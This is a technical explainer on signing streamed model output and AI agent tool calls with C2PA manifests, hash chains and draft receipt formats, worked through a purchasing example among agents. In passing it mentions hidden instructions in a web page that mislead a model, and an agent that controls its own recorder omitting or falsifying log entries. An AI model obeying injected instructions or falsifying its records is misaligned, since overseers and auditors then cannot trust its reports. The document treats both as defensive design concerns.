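3. It combines this hash with the hash of the fourth fragment, which came with the third.
4. It combines the result with a joint hash of the first two fragments, which also came with the third.
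5. It compares the final result with the hash in the manifest.

The signer may store any row of the hash tree in the manifest. The bottom row has one hash per fragment, which makes checks simple but the manifest large. The patent *How to sign digital streams* gives the example of a table of 50,000 hashes, which takes up 800 kilobytes even with MD5's short hashes. A viewer would have to download the table before the film could start. Storing only the top hash avoids this delay, but each of the 50,000 fragments then needs a proof of 16 hashes.

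The tree helps a viewer who receives the film gradually, but the signer still needs the whole film because every fragment affects the hashes higher in the tree. R could build such a tree only after its model had finished the summary, and by then an ordinary hash would be simpler.

### Live video in version 2.3

A live broadcaster has to sign before the programme ends. Version 2.3 supports this for video in the MP4 family of formats. The broadcaster divides the stream into segments and signs each one when it is complete. Segments last up to ten seconds, according to the video security company Irdeto. C2PA defines two methods for signing segments, and a validator doesn't have to support both.

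One method puts a full manifest in every segment. The manifest's hash covers only that segment, and the broadcaster signs the claim with its usual key and certificate. An extra assertion gives the segment's number, an identifier for the stream, and the identifier of the previous segment's manifest. The validator checks that the number has gone up, that the stream is the same, and that the previous manifest's identifier matches the last manifest it received. If segment 176 is missing, segment 177 fails because it refers to a manifest the validator hasn't received. *Manifest Box Validation*, from the documentation for the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's open-source validator, explains that this method needs no initialisation segment.

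The references between segments contain identifiers rather than hashes, although C2PA describes them as cryptographic links. The listed checks don't compare the signers of neighbouring segments. Someone with another trusted certificate could therefore make a false segment 176, copy the identifiers from the real one, sign it and substitute it for the real one. A validator should guard against this by requiring the same signer throughout.

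The other method uses session keys, which are temporary key pairs. The broadcaster sends one full manifest listing the public session keys in the initialisation segment, at the start of the stream. Each session key also signs the broadcaster's certificate, which shows that its holder is connected with the broadcaster. Every later segment needs only a small box containing its number, its hash, the manifest's identifier and a signature by a session key. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes a two-phase check, first of the manifest and then of each box.

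The manifest limits each session key to a set period and a minimum segment number. In C2PA's example, one key starts at segment 175 and the next an hour later at segment 1975, which implies two-second segments. Each key is valid for 65 minutes, so the two overlap for five minutes. If the broadcaster needs new keys or assertions, it sends a new manifest during the stream.

Session keys use much less bandwidth than a manifest in every segment. In Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026), session keys added 0.56% to bandwidth. In earlier work, putting a manifest in every segment added about 5% for video below 1.5 megabits per second. The figures come from different tests, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

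The methods also differ in which faults the checks listed in version 2.3 would catch:

| Fault | Manifest in every segment | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| A segment is missing | The next segment fails | The numbers have a gap, but no listed check looks for one |
| An old segment appears again | It fails because its number is too low | The number repeats, but no listed check looks for this |
| A segment comes from another stream | It fails because the stream identifier differs | It fails, unless it links to a manifest from which the validator can fetch the key |
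| A segment has no signature | It fails | It fails |
| The stream stops early | No check | No check |

Under the session-key method, C2PA requires the sequence numbers to rise by one each time, so a careful developer can easily detect gaps and repeats. Nobody can detect an early stop from the numbers, because neither method defines a signed end-of-stream marker. An early stop matters little to somebody watching football, who can see that the match hasn't finished, but P may not be able to tell that R's summary stopped just before a warning.

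A program that relays a live stream also has to handle gaps in what it receives. If the media server Norsk expects signed input but has no verified parent for a segment, it signs the segment without a link to a parent and notifies the operator. An agent relaying somebody else's data could do the same, so that one missing record doesn't stop the stream and an auditor can still see where the evidence is missing.

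### Four ways to sign streamed text

A two-second segment of video at 1.5 megabits per second contains 375,000 bytes, so a 64-byte signature adds almost nothing. A piece of R's summary may contain only 4 bytes, so the same signature would be 16 times its size. People also watch video in order and rarely do anything irreversible between segments, but P's software can act on "Choose supplier A" before the next words, "only if B is sold out", arrive.

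Suppose R's summary consists of 400 pieces of 4 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes, and the model writes 50 pieces a second. R sends each piece immediately, and any signature follows as soon as R can compute it.

| Scheme | Bytes added by signatures | Longest wait before P can check a piece | What P can verify partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign every piece | 25,600 | Almost none | Every piece so far |
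| Sign separate blocks of 50 pieces | 512 | 1 second | Each complete block by itself |
| Chain the hashes and sign every 50 pieces | 512 | 1 second | Everything up to the last signature |
| Sign once at the end | 64 | 8 seconds | Nothing |

These figures cover only the signatures. If a full 5-kilobyte manifest replaced each signature, signing every piece would add 2 megabytes, signing every 50 pieces 40 kilobytes, and signing once 5 kilobytes.

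#### Every piece

Signing every piece lets P stop at the first invalid one. *Authenticating Streamed Data in the Presence of Random Packet Loss* (Golle and Modadugu, 2001) rejected this approach because it required too much computation from sender and receiver. Modern signatures are fast enough for 50 pieces a second, but signing every piece would make R's summary 17 times as large.

Along with the 4 bytes, each of R's signatures also has to cover the piece's number and an identifier for the stream. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange genuine pieces into a text that R never wrote. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) illustrates this danger with a different kind of signature. A model's output probabilities for each word lie on an ellipse specific to that model, so a checker can recognise which model produced them. But each set of probabilities passes the check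 by itself, so an attacker can collect many genuine sets and arrange them to form a text that the model never wrote.

#### Separate blocks

Blocks need the same protection, but there are only eight of them. P can check block 5 without block 4, which helps if P receives only part of the stream or wants to forward part of it. If P loses a block's signature, it can't verify that block.

Stanford University's *Streams and Broadcasts* mentions a compromise by Wong and Lam, who sign many packets at once. Each packet carries its own short Merkle proof, so a receiver can check it even if others are lost. This works well for large packets, but for a block of 50 pieces, each proof would need about six hashes, or 192 bytes, three times the size of a signature.

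#### Chained hashes

In a hash chain, R's software combines the hash of each new piece with the result so far:

`new chain value = SHA-256(old chain value || hash of the new piece)`

P's software does the same calculation as the pieces arrive, so R doesn't have to send the hashes. After every 50 pieces, R signs the current chain value and the number of pieces so far. The value depends on all the earlier pieces and their order, so the signature after piece 200 also covers the first 150. P can discard the older signatures, and if one gets lost, the next one covers the same pieces.

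P must receive every piece to compute the chain. *Digital Signatures for Flows and Multicasts* lists reliable delivery as a requirement of an earlier chaining method, and broadcasts often don't meet it. Agents normally communicate over HTTPS, which delivers the bytes in order or reports a failure, so chaining suits them better than it suits broadcasters.

That earlier method runs the chain in the opposite direction. Each block contains the hash of the next, and the sender signs only the first block. That one signature lets the receiver check every block as it arrives. But according to the patent *How to sign digital streams*, the sender has to know the whole stream in advance, and R's model hasn't generated its last sentence when it writes the first. The method does work for a plan finished in advance. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses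 a chain like this for an agent's instructions. A staff member signs the start of the list, and the software releases one instruction at a time.

#### Once at the end

A single signature is the smallest option and can be an ordinary C2PA manifest for the complete summary. It may also be enough for P if P connects directly to R, because HTTPS already ensures that the pieces come from R's server in the right order, and the final manifest gives the auditor lasting evidence. Signing the pieces as they are sent is useful if a gateway between the companies can read and change the text, or if P acts early and wants proof of what it had read.

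For those cases, R could combine C2PA's session keys with a hash chain. R would introduce a session key in an opening manifest, sign the chain with that key every second, and finish with an ordinary manifest. The session key can stay in R's own software, so R doesn't have to call a cloud key service for every signature. The opening manifest could also list the price table and the web page as ingredients, since R's model has read them before it starts writing. P could then reject a bad source before the first word arrives. But C2PA has no initialisation segment for text, so developers would have to define a short header for the opening manifest to cover.

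### Two designs for streamed model output

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a hash chain for language model APIs, which send an answer as a series of small JSON messages. The service canonicalises and hashes each message, starting the chain from a hash of the request so that nobody can attach the answer to a different question. It may sign checkpoints and must sign the last message. In a prototype with a simulated model, a gateway took a median of 0.84 milliseconds to verify a stream with a checkpoint. This suggests that the cryptography isn't a bottleneck, although the test ran on one computer.

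*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) protects answers that pass through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several model companies. The part of the gateway that reads the text runs in a protected area of the computer that its operator can't inspect. It sends each piece of the answer through an encrypted channel and keeps a running hash. At the end, it signs a close-out record containing the hash, the number of bytes and a marker that the answer is complete. Preparing the record took less than 0.4 milliseconds in 95% of tests. The prototype also completed 30 streaming requests to live models on Amazon's cloud.

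In AEX, joining two small messages into one changes the chain, even if the words stay the same. Wang and Tian instead hash the stream of bytes, so the boundaries between network packets don't matter. R would do better to hash the text as bytes, because frameworks often collect several pieces before passing them on. The closing record would then have to include anything important from the JSON messages, such as why the model stopped.

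### Acting before the end

A valid signature on the first 200 pieces shows that R wrote them, but not that they make sense without the rest. Under Weng and colleagues' formal definition of a secure stream signature, an attacker breaks the scheme only by producing a valid stream that is not the beginning of one the signer signed. Cutting off the end therefore doesn't count as a forgery, although the same passage lists truncation among the attacks that such a scheme should prevent. A recipient can rule out truncation only if the stream has a signed ending.

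Wang and Tian recommend letting an application show verified text immediately but delaying irreversible actions until the close-out. P could apply the same rule. While the summary is arriving, P can look up supplier A's delivery terms or prepare a draft order, because it can discard both without harm. It should send the order only after checking the final manifest.

The rule is especially important for structured data. Suppose R streams a recommended order and P has received this much:

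`{"supplier":"A","quantity":10`

The next characters could be `}` or `00}`, so the quantity could be 10 or 1,000. Some software repairs incomplete JSON by adding the missing brace, which would turn the fragment into a valid order for 10. P's software should never do this with data that triggers an action.

R can avoid most of these problems by holding the summary until it is complete and sending it with an ordinary manifest, instead of streaming it. Streaming would save P at most eight seconds, and P has no person at a screen who would like to see the answer appear word by word. Streaming is worthwhile for reports that take many minutes, and for a continuous feed of prices from D, which has no end to wait for. D should make each update in the feed complete in itself, so that P can act on one signed price without waiting for the next.

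### Cut-offs, retries and corrections

If the connection fails after piece 230, P has signatures for the first 200 pieces but not the last 30. Guan defines separate results for a stream that broke off after a verified checkpoint and one that ended without any valid signature. P can keep the verified part as evidence of what R had written, but should not treat it as R's recommendation.

A summary can also be incomplete when nothing has failed. A model stops when it reaches its length limit, possibly in the middle of a sentence, and R's software might then sign the ending as usual. The closing record should therefore give the reason the model stopped. The format that AEX builds on already has a field for this, and the chain covers the field along with the text.

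After a cut-off, R should first try to resume. If its software has saved the text, it can resend the pieces from 201 onwards and continue the same chain. If R has to run the model again, the new summary will probably use different words and may recommend a different supplier. Joining the start of one attempt to the end of another would create a text that neither attempt produced. Wang and Tian rule this out by allowing a switch to another model only before the first piece of content goes out. If the stream fails later, the request ends without a close-out record.

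R should likewise give the second attempt a new stream identifier and state which stream it replaces. P then has to discard the first attempt and any plans based on it. The beginnings of both attempts have valid signatures, so an auditor could find signed text from R in favour of supplier A and a signed summary in favour of supplier B. The auditor can tell which one R stood by because R stated which stream was replaced.

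Corrections are harder, because R can't take back text that P has already read. If R notices a wrong price at piece 300, it can add a correction to the same stream, but P may already have used the price. If the summary is already complete, R can issue a new version and list the old one as its `parentOf` ingredient. R can't use C2PA's update manifest for this, since it requires the content to stay the same. R also has to notify P, because P has no reason to check a repository for a new version.

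If a gateway edits text on its way to P, P can't check the text early. Suppose P's company removes telephone numbers from all incoming text. The edited stream no longer matches R's chain, so R's checkpoints can't verify it. Guan therefore forbids checkpoints on edited streams. Instead, the gateway signs a statement at the end that links R's complete output to the edited version. P has to wait for that statement and trust that the gateway removed only the telephone numbers. If P needs to check R's text as it arrives, its validator should run before the gateway's filter.

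## Interactive tool calls, which have requests, replays and effects

A tool call includes a request and a response, and a fully signed price table, whether sent whole or in pieces, is only the response. The table is useful only as an answer to R's question. A call also takes place between two specific programs at a specific time, and it may change something in the world, as P's order does. A manifest describes an asset, so its standard fields leave out most of these details.

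D or T can put any missing fact in a custom assertion, and the signature will protect it. Enforcing it is harder, because a standard validator only confirms that nobody has changed a custom assertion. Someone would have to add these checks:

| Missing fact | What a custom assertion could hold | Check that a validator would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Hash of the request | Compare it with the request R sent |
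| Whether the answer is new | A one-time number chosen by R | Compare it with R's number, and refuse it a second time |
| How long the content holds | Expiry time | Compare it with the clock before acting |
| The recipient | The recipient's address | Compare it with the checking program's own address |
| The effect | Order number, quantity and outcome | Compare them with P's order and T's order status |
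| Authority | An approval signed by the approver | Verify the approver, the limit and whether the approval still holds |

A C2PA validator works from the asset, the manifest and its trust list. The checks in the table also depend on which program is checking, when, and what it has already sent or received. P's and R's validators would therefore need to store that history, unlike software for opening photographs.

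### Which question the table answers

Suppose R asks D for prices in Germany, and a gateway substitutes D's genuine answer to a question about Poland. If the table has no country column, the signature and the content hash both pass. D can prevent this by signing a hash of the request along with the table:

`request hash = SHA-256(canonical JSON of the tool's name, the arguments and a one-time number)`

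R chooses 16 random bytes as the one-time number. They tie the answer to this call and also stop outsiders from guessing the request.

R can check the request hash as soon as the table arrives. P can check it once R reveals the arguments and the number, as with the hash of the arguments in D's manifest.

The request hash doesn't cover anything D adds by itself. If R leaves out the currency, D may take it from R's account settings, and two identical requests can then get different answers. D should list such defaults in the same assertion.

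The meaning of a request can also change when the tool changes. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer for MCP in which a tool's author signs the tool's name, description and input format. R's software stores a hash of this definition and checks it against the current definition at each connection. If D's operator changes the description of "price" from before tax to after tax, R's software detects the change and either alerts someone or rejects the tool.

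MCPS also signs every message, but signing alone doesn't tie an answer to its question. D's signed answer repeats only the request's identifier, which may be a simple number such as 1 that two sessions can both use. A gateway could hold back the answer about Poland in one session and deliver it in the other, where its one-time number is new and its timestamp is recent. MCPS has an optional field that ties signatures to one encrypted connection, but R and D can't use it if a gateway ends that connection and opens its own.

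*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines a receipt format that closes this gap by using one signature to cover the hashes of both the input and the result. But XAIP doesn't add random bytes to the input, so R would have to include its one-time number there.

### Yesterday's table and repeated orders

C2PA credentials are meant to last. With a trusted time-stamp, yesterday's table validates today and may still validate in ten years. This suits a photograph, but it is dangerous for prices because they change. D can add an expiry time to the table, and P's software can refuse to order from it after that.

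An expiry time doesn't exclude every outdated table. If D's morning table is valid until midnight but D changes a price at noon, a gateway could deliver the morning version in the afternoon. R can detect this with its one-time number, because a table signed in the morning can't contain a number R generated that afternoon. If D shares one manifest among its customers, the expiry time can go in that manifest, but the number belongs in the receipt for each call.

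Replays matter more for orders. Someone who copies P's signed order for 100 pumps could send it to T again, and the signature would still be valid. Under Sharif's rules, T rejects any message that reuses a one-time number or is more than five minutes old, with an extra minute allowed for inaccurate clocks. T therefore only has to remember each number for six minutes. At 1,000 messages a second, that is 360,000 numbers, or about 12 megabytes as text.

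T must look up the one-time number, not a hash of the whole signed message. MCPS uses ECDSA signatures, and anyone can turn one valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one for the same message without the private key. The copy with the second signature has a different hash, so T would treat it as a new order if it looked up hashes.

The Acta receipts in Farley's draft have no one-time number unless an operator adds one. Farley recommends a default age limit of 24 hours for a receipt offered as current permission, but that is far too long for P's order. The draft does usefully separate live use from later examination. T should refuse an old order, whereas P's auditor should report the order's age and continue checking.

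T also has to distinguish a replay from a retry. If T doesn't answer, P may want to send the order again. T would reject the order as a replay if it had the same one-time number, but might ship the goods twice if it had a new one. The order therefore needs a second identifier that stays the same for every attempt, so T can recognise the order and return the original result. Payment services call this an idempotency key.

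### A signed order without an addressee

A one-time number protects only a recipient that has recorded it. Suppose another ordering service, U, accepts orders in the same format as T, and someone at T forwards P's order to U within the five minutes. U has no record of the number and P's signature is genuine, so U ships 100 pumps that P never ordered from it.

P can prevent this by putting T's address in the signed order, provided U checks the address and rejects orders meant for others. MCPS has a similar rule. Each program has a passport, a signed credential that ties its key to one web address, and a server must reject any passport whose address isn't the server's own. Taken literally, this rule requires P to have a separate passport for every server it uses. D's passport contains D's own address, so it shows where an answer came from but not whom it was for. An XAIP receipt is better here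 because its signed part identifies both the program that requested the call and the one that executed it.

R's summary has the same weakness as the order. R wrote it for P's needs and price limit, but someone could show it to another company as R's general recommendation. R can name P as the addressee in the summary's manifest. Validators shouldn't reject the summary just because someone else is reading it, since P may forward it to a colleague and an auditor may read it later. Only software that is about to act on the recommendation should have to check that it is the addressee, and reject the summary if it isn't.

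### An order that returns "ok" or nothing

T may answer P's order with the word "ok". A manifest for that answer would have a hard binding to those two bytes, whose hash is the same for every order T accepts. The important result is a new entry in T's database, which P can't hash.

T should instead sign the hash of P's order together with an order number, the time, and the quantity and price it accepted. P's software can then detect if T accepted an order for 10 pumps rather than 100. A custom C2PA assertion could hold these facts, but the manifest would be a large container for one assertion, attached to an almost empty asset. Under either format, P has only T's signed claim that the order exists until P queries its status or the goods arrive.

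If T rejects the order, it can sign the rejection. If T crashes, it sends nothing, so there is no asset for a manifest to describe. P then can't tell whether the order got lost, T failed to process it, or T placed it and the reply got lost.

An XAIP receipt records whether the call succeeded and, if not, whether the cause was a timeout, invalid data or another error. The recommended time limit is 30 seconds. If T doesn't respond, P has to write the receipt itself, and a timeout counts as `success: false`. A reader might conclude that no goods are coming, although T may already have packed them. P's operator can define another type for an unknown outcome, but other companies' software must treat unfamiliar types as ordinary errors.

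A log of the whole session records a missing reply more accurately. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format in which a tool call and its result are separate entries, linked by an optional identifier. If an order has no matching result, the log shows that P recorded no answer but does not classify the order as a failure.

P can handle all these cases with one procedure:

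1. Give the order a permanent number, sign it and save it before sending it.
2. Send it to T.
3. If T returns a signed receipt, compare it with the order and save both.
4. If T returns nothing, ask for the status of that order number.
5. Send the order again, under the same number, only if T has no record of it.

Because P saves the order first, evidence of the attempt survives even if P's own software crashes while waiting.

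### Permission to place the order

P's signature shows that the order came from P, but not that P was allowed to place it. In *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, Bu (2026) warns against combining such facts in one token or audit record. A user's authority, an agent's identity and the evidence of an action have different verifiers and go out of date at different rates. If P's software reduced all three to a single "Trusted" result, T might accept a genuine order that nobody had approved.

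Permission can change during a job. If P's finance department lowers P's spending limit from $1 million to $100,000 at noon, a $500,000 order is permitted at 11:55 but not at 12:05. A copy of the old approval in a manifest looks the same at both times. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes that audits record authorisation as something that changes over time, and link a user's intent to the resulting actions.

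Acta receipts record the permission check. Software between P and its tools compares each call with a policy and signs the decision to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for a person's approval. The receipt can include a hash of the policy files, so an auditor who has the files can confirm which rules applied. The software hashes each file separately because different files can produce the same text when joined, as "ab" and "c" do with "a" and "bc". The hash doesn't show whether the policy was still in force, so the auditor also needs the policy's dates.

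A receipt can list the evidence behind the decision, such as an approval from the finance department. P's software signs the receipt, so it could write "approved by finance" without asking anyone. Farley lets T count the approval as independent only if finance has signed it with its own key. T must get that key from somewhere other than the receipt and establish that P's software doesn't control it.

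P could reuse a genuine approval for a dozen orders, because Finance's signature covers the type of evidence, its state, a reference and usually a date, but not the tool or the decision. Finance can prevent this by using the hash of the exact order as the reference.

Acta also has a spending receipt that hides the budget from the seller, to prevent sellers from setting prices by what P can afford. The receipt gives the amount, the currency and a rough band for the share of the budget already used, such as "low" for less than 25%. A regular supplier may still be able to work out the budget. If P buys only from one supplier, and the band changes from low to medium when P's purchases total $250,000, the budget is about $1 million.

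An "allow" decision does not show that P sent the order. Farley calls for a separate receipt after the call has run, and warns that a missing receipt does not prove that the software blocked the call.

### Four draft formats

All four formats are Internet-Drafts, and none is an IETF standard.

| Format | What one record covers | Main fields | Who signs | Latest draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | A session | Messages, tool calls, results, reasoning, model | Whoever records the session | Revision 01, 31 August 2026, intended as a standard |
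| XAIP | One call | Hashes of input and result, both parties, success, duration | The executing agent and, optionally, the caller | Revision 02, June 2026, informational, expires 21 December 2026 |
| Acta | One permission decision | Tool, decision, reason, policy hash, time | The software that checks the policy | Revision 03, August 2026, informational, expires 2 March 2027 |
| MCPS | One message | Message hash, one-time number, time, passport | The sender | Revision 01, 21 August 2026, intended as a standard, expires 22 February 2027 |

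At least three other drafts cite the conversation records, according to IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, which shows some outside interest. Farley lists 11 implementations of Acta with more than 10,000 combined downloads a month, but eight of them come from Farley's own project, and the total is tiny compared with MCP's 400 million. Sharif cites a scan of 518 production MCP servers in which 41% had no authentication. Many operators therefore have simpler problems to fix before they sign messages.

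The conversation records are technically the closest to C2PA. They use the same COSE signatures, can include X.509 certificates and can be stored separately from the signature. Part of the header is unsigned, including the vendor's name and the start time, so a reader should take these from the signed record. The other three formats sign canonical JSON, which suits agent developers better than JUMBF. MCPS has chains of authorities like C2PA's, but any company can run its own authority. A passport an agent issues to itself always gets the lowest trust level.

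C2PA is stronger than XAIP when someone checks a record much later. The executing agent reports the time in an XAIP receipt itself, and a verifier must use the signer's current keys. If D has replaced its key and withdrawn the old one, an auditor may be unable to verify a genuine receipt from six months ago. D's operator can reduce this problem by adding an outside time-stamp, as C2PA does, and keeping the old public keys available.

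XAIP fits P's order best. T signs as the executing agent and P as the caller. T sends P the text of the receipt, and P's software signs it without revealing P's private key, or refuses if the details are wrong. The draft doesn't require P to check anything before signing, so P's operator has to add that rule.

When R calls D, D's server should sign as the executing agent and R as the caller. The format allows this because a tool's server can also issue receipts. If R signed as the executing agent and P as the caller, D wouldn't sign at all, and P would have R's account of the table plus P's own signature on a result P never saw.

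A conversation record is more useful for investigating R itself, because it can contain everything R's model received, including W's page and any hidden instructions in it. R's operator can't simply hand the record to P, since it may also contain passwords, other suppliers' prices and personal information. The hidden instructions may also mislead a model that an auditor uses to read the record. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping the records for at least 12 months, long enough for an audit six months after the order.

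MCPS protects messages in transit between programs. Software that doesn't support it ignores the extra field it adds to messages, so operators can introduce it gradually. A gateway can also strip the field, as media platforms strip manifests, and the message will still be accepted unless the server requires a minimum trust level and refuses unsigned messages.

### False and missing entries

Like a manifest, each of these records proves only what its signer stated. R can sign a receipt for a call that never took place. A second signature makes this harder, but P and T could agree on a false record. xkumakichi also points out that two signatures from programs under one operator aren't two independent witnesses.

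A signed log can also be incomplete. Each Acta receipt can contain the hash of the one before it, as in the intent chain. If they do, deleting a receipt from the middle of the log causes a mismatch in the next one. But if P's software issues 40 receipts in a day and P's operator deletes the last one to hide an order, the other 39 still pass every check.

To expose the deletion, P's software has to regularly sign the number of receipts and the hash of the latest one, and deposit this statement where P's operator can't change it. With hourly deposits, the operator could still remove receipts from the last hour. An operator could also keep two consistent histories and show a different one to each auditor, and the auditors would discover this only by comparing the histories they were shown.

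Even a complete chain covers only the calls that reached the recording software. If P's model reaches T by another route, the call produces no receipt. Birkholz and colleagues note that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, so P's operator should run the recorder separately from the agent. If an auditor finds 13 orders in T's receipts but 12 in P's log, either P's log is missing an order or someone has placed one in P's name.

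### Credentials for files, receipts for calls

A combined design uses receipts for calls inside the workflow and C2PA credentials for files that leave it, since the next reader of those files may have no software for receipts. A contract can set the receipt format for P's and T's servers, but a manager who opens R's chart probably has at most a C2PA viewer.

In the purchase example, the two systems would work together like this:

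1. D returns the price table with a receipt that contains the hashes of the request and the table. W does the same for its page.
2. R puts the hashes of these receipts in a custom assertion in the summary's manifest. The chart's manifest needs only the hash of D's receipt.
3. R sends P both files, along with the receipts that P is allowed to see.
4. P checks the manifests and compares the receipts with the listed hashes.
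5. P puts the hashes of the two files in its order, and T returns a receipt for the order.

Each record can link only to earlier records. The chart's manifest can contain the hash of D's receipt, which already exists, but not the hash of a receipt for delivering the chart, because that receipt contains the chart's own hash. R must embed the manifest before hashing the PNG for the delivery receipt, because embedding changes the file.

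The main advantage is that each record can stay simple, so T doesn't have to read JUMBF containers and image viewers don't have to process one-time numbers. The design also saves space. An XAIP receipt with both signatures is about 700 bytes, so a job with 500 calls produces 350 kilobytes of receipts, compared with 2.5 megabytes for 500 small manifests. R can combine the receipts' hashes in a Merkle tree and put only the root and the number of receipts in the summary's manifest.

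Confidentiality is also easier, because R can publish the chart with only the hashes of its receipts and show the receipts to an auditor later. If a gateway strips the chart's manifest, the delivery receipt still contains the hash of the original file, so P can detect the change and ask R for another copy.

Running two systems has serious drawbacks, however. P's operator needs two validators and has to manage two sets of keys, trusted authorities and revocation rules. P also has to archive the receipts along with the manifests that refer to them. The link between the systems is weak, because a standard C2PA viewer doesn't check it. The viewer can mark the chart as Trusted even when every receipt behind it is missing or false, so the manager may believe that someone has verified the whole workflow.

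The receipt formats are also still changing. Farley's latest revision writes the hash that links receipts differently from earlier revisions, and it treats policy hashes from older software as labels that nobody can recompute. An operator who adopts a draft now should save each receipt with its software version and the rules for checking it.

One system is enough for some workflows. A newsroom that publishes many pictures and makes few important calls could use C2PA alone and put the details of each call in a custom assertion. P's company could start with receipts alone, because the order is where it can lose money and the chart is the only media file. It could add credentials once people outside the workflow start using R's files. The two systems could then share a signing service, a time-stamp authority and an archive. This would remove some duplicate work, but the company would still need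 two validators.
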